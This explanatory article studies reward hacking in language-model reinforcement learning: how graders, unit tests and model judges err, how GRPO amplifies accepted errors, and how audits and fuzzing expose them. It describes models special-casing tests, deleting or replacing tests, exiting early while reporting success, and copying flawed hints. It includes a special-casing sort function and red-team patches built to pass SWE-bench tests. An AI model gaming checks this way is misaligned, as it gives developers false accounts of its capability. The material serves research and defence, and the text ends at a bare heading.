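# Reward hacking and the gap between training reward and real capability in language models

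## How reinforcement learning rewards a language model

A language model produces text one piece at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it has learned. Developers first train it to predict a vast body of existing text, then train it further on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for this later stage. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software changes the model slightly to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader, which research papers often call a verifier, can be a program, a test suite or another model. The training reward is the average score the grader gives.

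Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing the task as intended. A model that does this can earn more and more reward without getting better at the task. Judging a model's ability from a training run therefore requires knowing what the reward measures.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which covers much of the current work. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a function that checks the answer. Lambert (2025) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the *Tulu 3* team originally planned to call these rewards "ground truth". But many checkable tasks have no single true answer. For example,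 many different programs can do the same job, and each can be run to see whether it works. A reward is called "verifiable" if such a check exists, even if the check is a poor one.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic. At each step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, a set of rules scored all 512 attempts, and the software updated the model. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, producing more than five million attempts, far more than any team could read.

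The model gained real skill. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and DeepSeek had taken the mathematical training questions only from competitions before 2023.

The update follows a rule named group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

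$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the grader's score for attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the average score of all the attempts at that question, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of how widely they spread. $A_i$ is the attempt's "advantage". The update makes the text of that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full procedure also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

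When all the attempts at a question receive the same score, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. The formula strongly reinforces a rare success, whether it comes from real skill or a new trick. If the grader accepts one attempt in sixteen, that attempt has an advantage of 3.87, and each of the other fifteen has −0.26.

### Three kinds of grader

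Developers usually grade code with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Lambert's example is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with tests for n = 0, 1 and 10. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Larger tasks work the same way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, describes how developers take a bug report and its eventual fix from a public software project, restore the project to its state before the fix, and reward the model if tests that used to fail now pass. In both cases, the tests check only the inputs that their writers thought to include.

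An answer matcher suits mathematics and other questions with a short final result. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it writes out its working and puts 77 in a marked box. The matcher extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the stored one, without checking the working. A matcher that compares strings of characters can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its notation, since it treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

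Where neither method fits, as with medical advice or open-ended writing, developers use a model judge, a language model that grades responses. The judge may be given a reference answer, a list of criteria, or only the question. It can assess things no simple program can, but it has its own weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

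DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in long runs. It relied on answer matching and test cases instead. Rules and tests are harder to fool than a judge in some respects, but they are still programs with gaps. Lambert describes models as robust to reward hacking in mathematics and code, which is too generous as a general rule. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and found mistakes in all three kinds of grader, some of which models learned to exploit.

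The reward can also include things other than correctness. DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for accuracy and for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right tags, and gave the two equal weight. Some of the rise in such a reward may come from the model learning to use the tags.

### When the grader is wrong

A small invented case shows how a grader's mistakes enter training. The task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the grader tests it on three lists. One attempt reads:

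```python
def sort_list(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if xs == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    if xs == [9, 7, 8, 7]:
        return [7, 7, 8, 9]
    return xs
```

These are the three lists in the tests, so the function passes, but given [2, 1], it returns [2, 1]. This is called special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected outputs for known test inputs without solving the general problem.

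Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at this task, with the following results.

| What the attempt contains | Attempts | Correct? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general sort | 4 | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| A general sort, cut off by a time limit on an overloaded machine | 1 | Yes | 0 | −0.77 |
| Special-casing | 2 | No | 1 | +1.29 |
| Other wrong code | 9 | No | 0 | −0.77 |

The training reward is 6/16, or 37.5%. The true success rate, the share of attempts that do what the developer intended, is 5/16, or about 31%.

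The gap comes from two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when the grader rewards a wrong attempt, and its rate is the share of wrong attempts that are rewarded, here 2 of 11, or 18%. A false rejection occurs when the grader rejects a correct attempt, and its rate is the share of correct attempts that are rejected, here 1 of 5, or 20%. The hacked share is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, here 2 of 6, or 33%. It is easy to confuse with the false-acceptance rate, but the two can differ widely. If nearly all attempts are wrong, a grader that accepts only a few percent of the wrong ones can still produce a large hacked share.

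The last column matters most for training. The update reinforces the special-casing attempts exactly as much as the honest ones, and it discourages the correct function that ran out of time just as much as broken code. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

A program with an accidental bug that the tests miss counts towards the hacked share just as a deliberate trick does, and the grader cannot tell the two apart. In the software tasks that *Coding or Cheating?* examines, a model may also recover the project's own fix from the files around it and submit that. The code is correct and should pass the tests, but the model has not solved the problem. Whether such an attempt counts as a success depends on what the developer meant to measure, which the developer has to decide before counting anything.

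*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed reward hacking as one of five research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The paper described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, and named Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) among its causes. In language models, reward hacking first appeared as wordy, confident answers that scored highly with a reward model. It later appeared in coding as special-casing, deleted tests and programs that exit early while reporting success.

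DeepSeek observed reward hacking when it trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1.

Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In overfitting, as Lambert explains, the scores on the training examples and on new ones measure the same task. In reward hacking, the model gets better at what the grader measures, but the grader measures the wrong thing. Testing a model on new questions therefore exposes overfitting but may not expose reward hacking if the same grader marks the answers.

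### Capability, reward and the tendency to cheat

Even a model's true success rate does not quite measure what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Here, "tried" means that the model's output is directed at the task itself, and implies nothing about the model's inner life.

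A propensity is what a model tends to do, which can easily differ from what it is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may know how to explain the making of a bioweapon and still decline to. Propensities also affect scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents tests for four of them, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance.

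A model's tendency to cheat can hide a skill it has. Suppose two models special-case every sorting task they are given, one because it can't write a general sort and the other because training made the shortcut more likely, even though it could easily write one. Both earn the same reward and have a true success rate of zero, but only the second has the skill, and a user might well bring it out with a different prompt.

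None of this is very serious for sorting, but it becomes serious when the skill is dangerous. Many AI companies have published safety policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists what they share. The policies specify when to test a model's capabilities, for example during training and before and after release. They include plans to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before safeguards are ready, and they state an intention not to underestimate what a model can do. That last aim is difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which counts hacking, weapons knowledge and manipulation among the capabilities to watch, warns that the worst behaviour a test finds is normally only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

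Suppose a developer trains a model to find security flaws in software, and the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The model may be finding more flaws. It may instead have discovered something that the grader wrongly counts as a flaw, which would leave its skill unchanged (although tricking a grader can itself take some skill at hacking). Or it may have been finding the flaws all along and only now learned to report them in the format the grader accepts, in which case it had the dangerous skill before the reward rose. The reward can also stay flat while the model improves, if the grader rejects good work. Before acting on the reward, the developer has to decide how much it shows about the model's skill and what else to measure.

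## What a rising reward can and cannot tell you

The training reward depends on three quantities, and only one of them measures success at the task. Let $c$ be the true success rate, $a$ the false-acceptance rate and $b$ the false-rejection rate, and suppose the grader scores each attempt 0 or 1. A share $c$ of the attempts is correct, and the grader accepts $1-b$ of those. The other $1-c$ are wrong, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of those. Adding the two gives the training reward $R$:

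$$R = (1-b)c + a(1-c) = a + (1-a-b)c$$

In the sorting example, $a$ is 2/11, $b$ is 1/5 and $c$ is 5/16, which gives the reward of 6/16 found by counting.

### Three ways the reward can rise

$R$ can rise because the model succeeds more often (as long as $a+b$ is below 1), because the grader accepts more of the wrong attempts, or because it rejects fewer of the correct ones. A reward curve shows only $R$, so you can't use it alone to distinguish these causes. Two invented cases with the same starting point show how misleading the curve can be.

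| | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Case 1: the grader accepts more wrong work | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Case 2: the model improves, but the grader rejects more correct work | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In the first case the model succeeds exactly as often as before, but the reward rises from 0.39 to 0.66 and the hacked share from 8% to 45%. A developer who measured $a$ and $b$ at the start, and assumed they still held, would solve the equation for $c$:

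$$c = \frac{R-a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.66-0.05}{0.85} \approx 0.72$$

The developer would then report that the success rate had risen from 40% to 72%. In the second case, the same calculation gives 39%, so the developer would conclude that training had achieved nothing, even though the model had gone from solving 40% of the tasks to 60%.

A fall in $b$ can also raise the reward without the model solving any more problems. If $b$ drops from 0.40 to 0.10 because the model learns to write its answers in the expected format, while $c$ stays at 0.40 and $a$ at 0.05, the reward rises from 0.27 to 0.39.

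The error rates can change even when the grader doesn't. The rate $a$ is the share of the model's own wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and training changes which wrong attempts the model makes. If the model stops writing programs that crash and starts special-casing, $a$ goes up. Similarly, $b$ goes up if the model's correct answers start to use a notation that the grader can't read. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of graders that worked without a reference answer. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the graders accepted rose from 32% to 83%. The graders also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens during a training run. Still, a developer who wants to compare two checkpoints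 (copies of the model saved at different points in training) should measure the error rates at both.

### Random errors

Some errors do little harm. Suppose the grader errs at random, so that every wrong attempt has the same chance $a$ of acceptance and every correct attempt the same chance $b$ of rejection. Correct attempts then earn $1-b$ on average and wrong ones earn $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1-a-b$$

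which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the average score of the group from each score, so the constant $a$ in the equation for $R$ cancels out and the learning signal scales with $J$. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. At 0 the grader might as well toss a coin, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, where each attempt is either good or bad, the success rate on a given task changes at the rate

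$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether the model improves or gets worse. The last two factors make learning slow on tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were as follows.

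| $J$ | $a$ | $b$ | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The model learned something even from a very poor grader, as long as $J$ was positive. The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances harm training somewhat more than false rejections. They also show that the level of the reward is a poor measure of how many problems a model can solve. The identity implies that a model that solves 16.0% of the problems would earn a reward of about 0.05 from the first grader, while one that solves 14.6% would earn about 0.74 from the second.

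If errors are random and their rates stay constant, the reward changes by $J$ times the change in the success rate. With a $J$ of 0.7, a rise of 0.14 in the reward means a rise of 0.20 in the success rate.

The theory predicts that random errors slow learning but don't change the accuracy the model eventually reaches. The experiment ran for only 1,410 steps, which is too short to tell whether the model was learning more slowly or would level off at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues also show that the prediction fails when training penalises drift from a reference model, as GRPO usually does. The penalty then balances the reward at a point that depends on $J$, so a noisier grader leaves the model with a lower final accuracy.

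Other experiments fit the theory less well. In one reported by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of the verdicts flipped, against 75.9% with none flipped. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. A model's benchmark score can rise even when the reward contains no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on the same benchmark when trained on purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when trained on correct ones. Researchers still dispute the reason, but the model may have seen the benchmark before, and the gains largely vanished on a newer competition.

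### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Random grading errors don't steer training toward any particular kind of wrong answer, because all wrong answers earn the same reward on average. But when an error depends on something the model can control, training can teach the model to trigger it. Suppose the grader accepts any program that exits early while reporting success, and that the model solves the task 30% of the time when it tries honestly. An honest attempt earns 0.3 on average and an early exit earns 1. Even if only one attempt in a hundred exits early at first, the updates will tend to make early exits more common until they dominate. Yet at the start the grader looks excellent, with a false-acceptance rate of about 1.4% and, assuming no false rejections, a $J$ of about 0.99.

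This is why $J$ is a poor guide to such errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against graders with deliberately planted errors and found the outcomes difficult to predict from either $J$ or the overall error rate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training as robust to erroneous rewards, but it rates its graders by how well they agree with a much stronger language model, so a flaw shared by a grader and that model would not count as an error.

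### Hackable rewards and overoptimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a reward that can go wrong in this way. A policy, written $\pi$, is a model's rule for choosing what to do. Let $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ be the average returns that a policy earns under two reward functions. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

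$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

If $V_1$ is the training reward and $V_2$ is the true success rate, changing the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward but lowers the success rate.

One example is a robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns a point for the attic and a point for the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no change that raises its score can reduce the number of clean rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot can raise its score from 0 to 1 by cleaning only the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which reduces the number of clean rooms from two to one.

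Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes all those that can choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. Nearly every imperfect grader is therefore hackable by their definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this makes "unhackable" far too restrictive a standard. The definition also counts a pair as hackable when a harmful change is possible, even though training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with hand-made imperfect rewards in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

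For the learned reward models of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two scores come apart. Human judgements cost too much to collect in the quantities they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score "gold". They used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked both scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

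$$G(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the slope is zero. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and roughly the same $\alpha$, so their peaks came later and higher. Penalising drift from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

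A developer can't use this formula to find the peak from the training reward alone, because fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy score and found no satisfactory formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the gold formula fits methods that train no separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a new law that accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

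Studies of automatic graders have found a wider range of outcomes than this single hump. In those that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the true success rate sometimes stalled while the reward kept rising, and sometimes collapsed. When the model could overwrite the grader, its hacking attempts sometimes failed at first and died away, then returned and succeeded. Whether the model could find and reproduce an error mattered more than how common the error was at the start. Gupta and Joshi considered the lack of a theory of such errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field.

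### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of such a theory, though for plain gradient ascent, in which each update moves the model in the direction that raises the reward fastest. They keep the grader fixed and assume that it never rejects correct work. Every accepted attempt is then either correct or a "hack", their word for any false acceptance. If $q$ is the hacked share,

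$$c = R(1-q)$$

The success rate gains when the grader accepts more attempts and loses when the accepted attempts shift towards hacks. Writing a dot for the rate of change over time, they show that the reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some moment in training,

$$R\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot R$$

When the reward and the hacked share (the fraction of the reward earned by hacking) both rise, the success rate falls only if the extra hacking outweighs the gain in reward. Suppose the reward is 0.50 and the hacked share is 20%, so the success rate is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%. The reward then rises to 0.55. If the hacked share rises to 25%, the success rate is 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41%, and the model has improved slightly despite hacking more. If the hacked share rises to 30%, the success rate falls to 38.5%. The break-even point is a hacked share of about 27%. A growing hacked share is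 therefore a warning, but it does not by itself show that the model is succeeding less often.

The authors then ask what makes the hacked share grow. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to change the model's parameters so as to raise most quickly the log-probability of correct attempts, hacks and rejected attempts respectively. The odds that an accepted attempt is a hack change according to

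$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = R(1-R)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The second term in the brackets, "hack bias", is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted attempts, so the update pushes harder towards hacks as that share grows.

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct attempts. For example, rejected programs on a coding task might fail mostly because they print extra text. The model then learns to print only the expected output, which special-cased programs may do even more reliably than general ones. Leakage is negative when, for example, careful reasoning separates correct attempts from rejected ones and the hacks skip it. If negative leakage outweighs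 the bias, the hacked share shrinks.

In one set of experiments, a simplified model chose among a fixed list of responses whose correctness was known. Every run started with a reward of two thirds. When half of the accepted responses were hacks at the start, correctness fell throughout. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 10% both reward and correctness rose. In further runs, the starting share of hacks stayed at 30% and only the features of the rejected responses changed. Correctness began to fall almost at once in one version and kept improving in another. Two runs can therefore start with the same reward and the same share of hacks and end with very different correctness.

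### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone trying to detect the hacks can do with the training data. They assume a record of every task, attempt and grader verdict, along with all the model's parameters, probabilities and updates. The record leaves out only independent information about which attempts are correct.

The first limit is that the record of a training run cannot show whether there are any hacks at all. Two hypothetical worlds have the same grader, but everything it accepts is correct in one, and some of it is wrong in the other. If both runs start from the same model with the same random draws, the model makes the same attempts and gets the same verdicts and updates, so the two records are identical at every step. An alarm that uses only the record must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its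 false alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted attempts are hacks doesn't help identify which ones. If the correct attempts were hacks and the hacks were correct, the record would still be the same. A method using only the record would therefore give each attempt the same label in both cases, and that label would be wrong in one of them. In at least one case, the method would mislabel at least half the accepted attempts.

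The same swap shows that no adjustment to training is guaranteed to cure reward hacking. If an adjustment makes hacks rarer without reducing correct attempts, it would make correct attempts rarer after the swap. This applies to the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which limits how far the model moves regardless of whether it moves towards correct work or towards hacks.

In the sorting task, the training log would look the same whether the developer wanted a function that sorts any list or one that handles only the three lists in the tests. Special-casing those lists would be a perfectly good solution in the second case. It is a hack only if the developer wanted the general function, and the grader's verdicts do not record which function the developer wanted.

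### Correcting training with audits

The missing information can come from audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of attempts is actually correct. Moya and colleagues use audits of accepted attempts to estimate which direction of parameter change makes hacks more likely, and they subtract it from each update. By itself, this can also make correct attempts rarer, because the same parameters produce both, so they first remove the part of the correction that would change the reward. To a first approximation, the grader then accepts attempts as often as it would have without the correction, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct attempts.

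If the audits cover all the hacks and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards them, hacks become rarer and correct attempts more common. If the correction also meets a further condition on its strength, the effect of the initial share of hacks decays exponentially. Some hacking can remain if the reward keeps pushing towards it, but a stronger correction lowers the limit on how much.

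The researchers tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, with a digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives a rule, such as "1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12", and six digits to convert. For 122112 the answer is 211212212112. The grader checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also includes a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one mistake, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the grader rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO from the same starting point, with and without the correction, five times each.

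| | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the reward became nearly perfect while the model almost entirely stopped doing the task. In the identity, $a$ rose from 0.56 to 0.99 and $c$ fell from 0.31 to 0.02. $J$ would not have predicted this, because it was 0.44 at the start and can never be negative for a grader that accepts all correct work.

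The last three rows have almost the same reward, although the success rate is 2% in one and above 95% in the other two. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 checks per run. A simpler version, which subtracts the estimated direction towards hacks without adjusting for reward, did about as well in the end (98.4% correct with full auditing). The adjustment mainly sped up the improvement. These audits become part of the training, so a developer would need a separate sample to measure the result.

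### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that a collapse like this can happen, but not how often. The model was tiny, its earlier training had taught it the hack, and the hack was available ready-made in every prompt. In DeepSeek's much larger run, accuracy on competition problems rose sharply during training.

The theory assumes that the grader and the mix of tasks stay fixed, but developers may add tests or move on to harder problems partway through training. Either change can suddenly shift the reward even if the model hasn't changed, so rewards are comparable only between checkpoints scored by the same grader on the same tasks.

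It also assumes that the grader never rejects correct answers, though real graders often do. The three limits still hold without this assumption, because even more possible worlds then fit the same record. But the success rate can be higher than the reward, as in the second case at the start, where the reward was 0.38 and the success rate was 0.60. Auditing accepted attempts can't reveal this, so the developer also has to check some rejected ones. The guarantee for the correction weakens too, because total correctness can fall even as hacks become rarer, if the model produces fewer of the correct answers that the grader was rejecting.

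The most important assumption is that there is no other evidence of correctness. The limits rule out a method that works in every world consistent with the grader's verdicts, but most developers know a good deal about which world they are in. For example, anyone who knows that the task was to sort any list can read the special-cased sorting function and see that it is wrong. The function's text was already in the record, so the new evidence is the reader's knowledge of the task. Similarly, a warning sign computed from the record, such as a shift in the model's answer probabilities, can work on a particular kind of task if someone has already checked that it accompanies wrong answers there.

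Hacks are not always this easy to spot by reading. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems graded by a model judge. The hacks it observed were ordinary wrong solutions, which a reader can catch only by working through the problem.

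## Checking a reward based on unit tests

Wrong solutions that look like honest work are easier to expose in code than in most other fields, because anyone can run the code again on new inputs. A developer can do this before training to estimate how often a set of tests accepts wrong programs, and after training to rescore the model's accepted programs.

Wrong code can pass because the tests are too weak to catch an honest mistake, because the model has special-cased the tests, or because it has interfered with them, for example by replacing the function that runs them. Extra tests can expose honest mistakes and special-casing, but they don't help if the model can replace them too, so the developer also has to check which files and functions the model's code can change.

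### Auditing the tests before training

People who collect training tasks from public software projects usually check the tests only minimally. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they accept a task if the project's own fix passes the tests and the unfixed code fails them. This check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that wrong fixes fail or that all correct fixes pass.

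The obvious way to look for false acceptances is to try to write wrong code that passes the tests. Rajan (2026) did this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports with tests. Rajan gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix (the reference fix). The model proposed up to three patches per task, intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches against the tests, then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

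On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and an audit that uses a weaker attacker than the model in training will probably miss some exploits that model could find.

Comparing submissions with the reference fix helps avoid counting correct fixes as exploits. An earlier version of the paper reported a rate of 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the attacker had passed only by submitting the reference fix. When Rajan stopped showing Sonnet 5.5 the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were still the reference fix, possibly because the easiest way to pass the tests can be to fix the bug when it is small.

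A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct, because bug reports leave many details open. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers Sonnet 5.5's rate from 57.8% to 21.8%.

These rates show what the tests permit, but the hacked share also depends on what a model submits. Rajan therefore examined data that developers had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each attempt because its code passed the tests. Rajan's checks reached a verdict on 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference fix, and the result depended heavily on the criterion.

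| What counts as wrong | Share of the 873 attempts |
|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference fix on any input | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input that the bug report describes | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 also judges the difference to be a wrong fix | 6.9% |

A similar procedure gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third. No person labelled any of these cases. When a second model reviewed the first set, the rate was 6.4% if both reviews had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough.

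Zhang and colleagues found a higher share in SWE-Gym, another collection of software tasks. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model and counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a test script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong and a further 37.3% remained undecided. The models, tasks and criteria differ from Rajan's, so a developer can't assume that a hacked share measured in another project applies to their own.

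### Tests that reject correct code

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the tests rejected reasonable fixes. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each check in the tests that a fix had to pass. If either model suspected that a check was unfair, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the bug report and ran the tests on them. On 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. Many of these tests required behaviour that wasn't specified in the bug report, or the exact wording of a message that wasn't quoted there. Whether an alternative fix is reasonable is a judgement. Two authors separately reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

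The faults were most common on tasks that seemed hard. In a training set of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes for 74% of the tasks that the 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and for 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the task description, the model succeeded on the repaired tasks in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. A task that never yields reward may therefore have bad tests rather than be too difficult for the model.

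### Fuzzing and repairing the grader

Fuzzing is a standard way to find software bugs by feeding a program many odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to graders. Ray took tasks with known answers, generated wrong attempts of known types, and ran each attempt through both the grader and a stricter version of it. For code, the wrong attempts included programs that special-cased the visible tests and programs that printed the expected text instead of returning the right value. A wrong attempt that only the original grader accepts points to a missing check.

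Ray tried this on simple Python functions with a deliberately faulty grader, which accepted 55% of the wrong programs. Ignoring printed text cut that share to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Because Ray planted the faults, the percentages don't show how common such faults are in practice.

Rajan used a related method on real graders for scientific tasks, such as fitting parameters to data. He corrupted the correct results, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows, rather than inventing wrong answers. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows in a table and its smallest value, so it accepted a table whose other entries were not numeric. Rajan's language-model attackers had not hacked any of these five tasks, so it is worth trying both methods.

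Repairing weak tests is harder than finding them. Rajan asked a language model to write new tests that would block the wrong patches it had found. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, the reference fix failed 65, so those tests would have rejected correct work. Rajan also asked a model judge whether new tests worked, but 30 of the 61 positive verdicts he could check were wrong, so running the tests is still necessary. It is safer to keep a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan obtained working tests by this rule for 290 of the 324 wrong patches he eventually confirmed in the SWE-agent-LM data.

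Even carefully repaired tests can accept wrong patches. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version of this set of software tasks, but Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Unusually high pass rates on the tasks an audit flags are weak evidence that the audit is correct. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the flagged tasks were easier to pass, with or without hacking.

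### Honest mistakes, special-casing and interference

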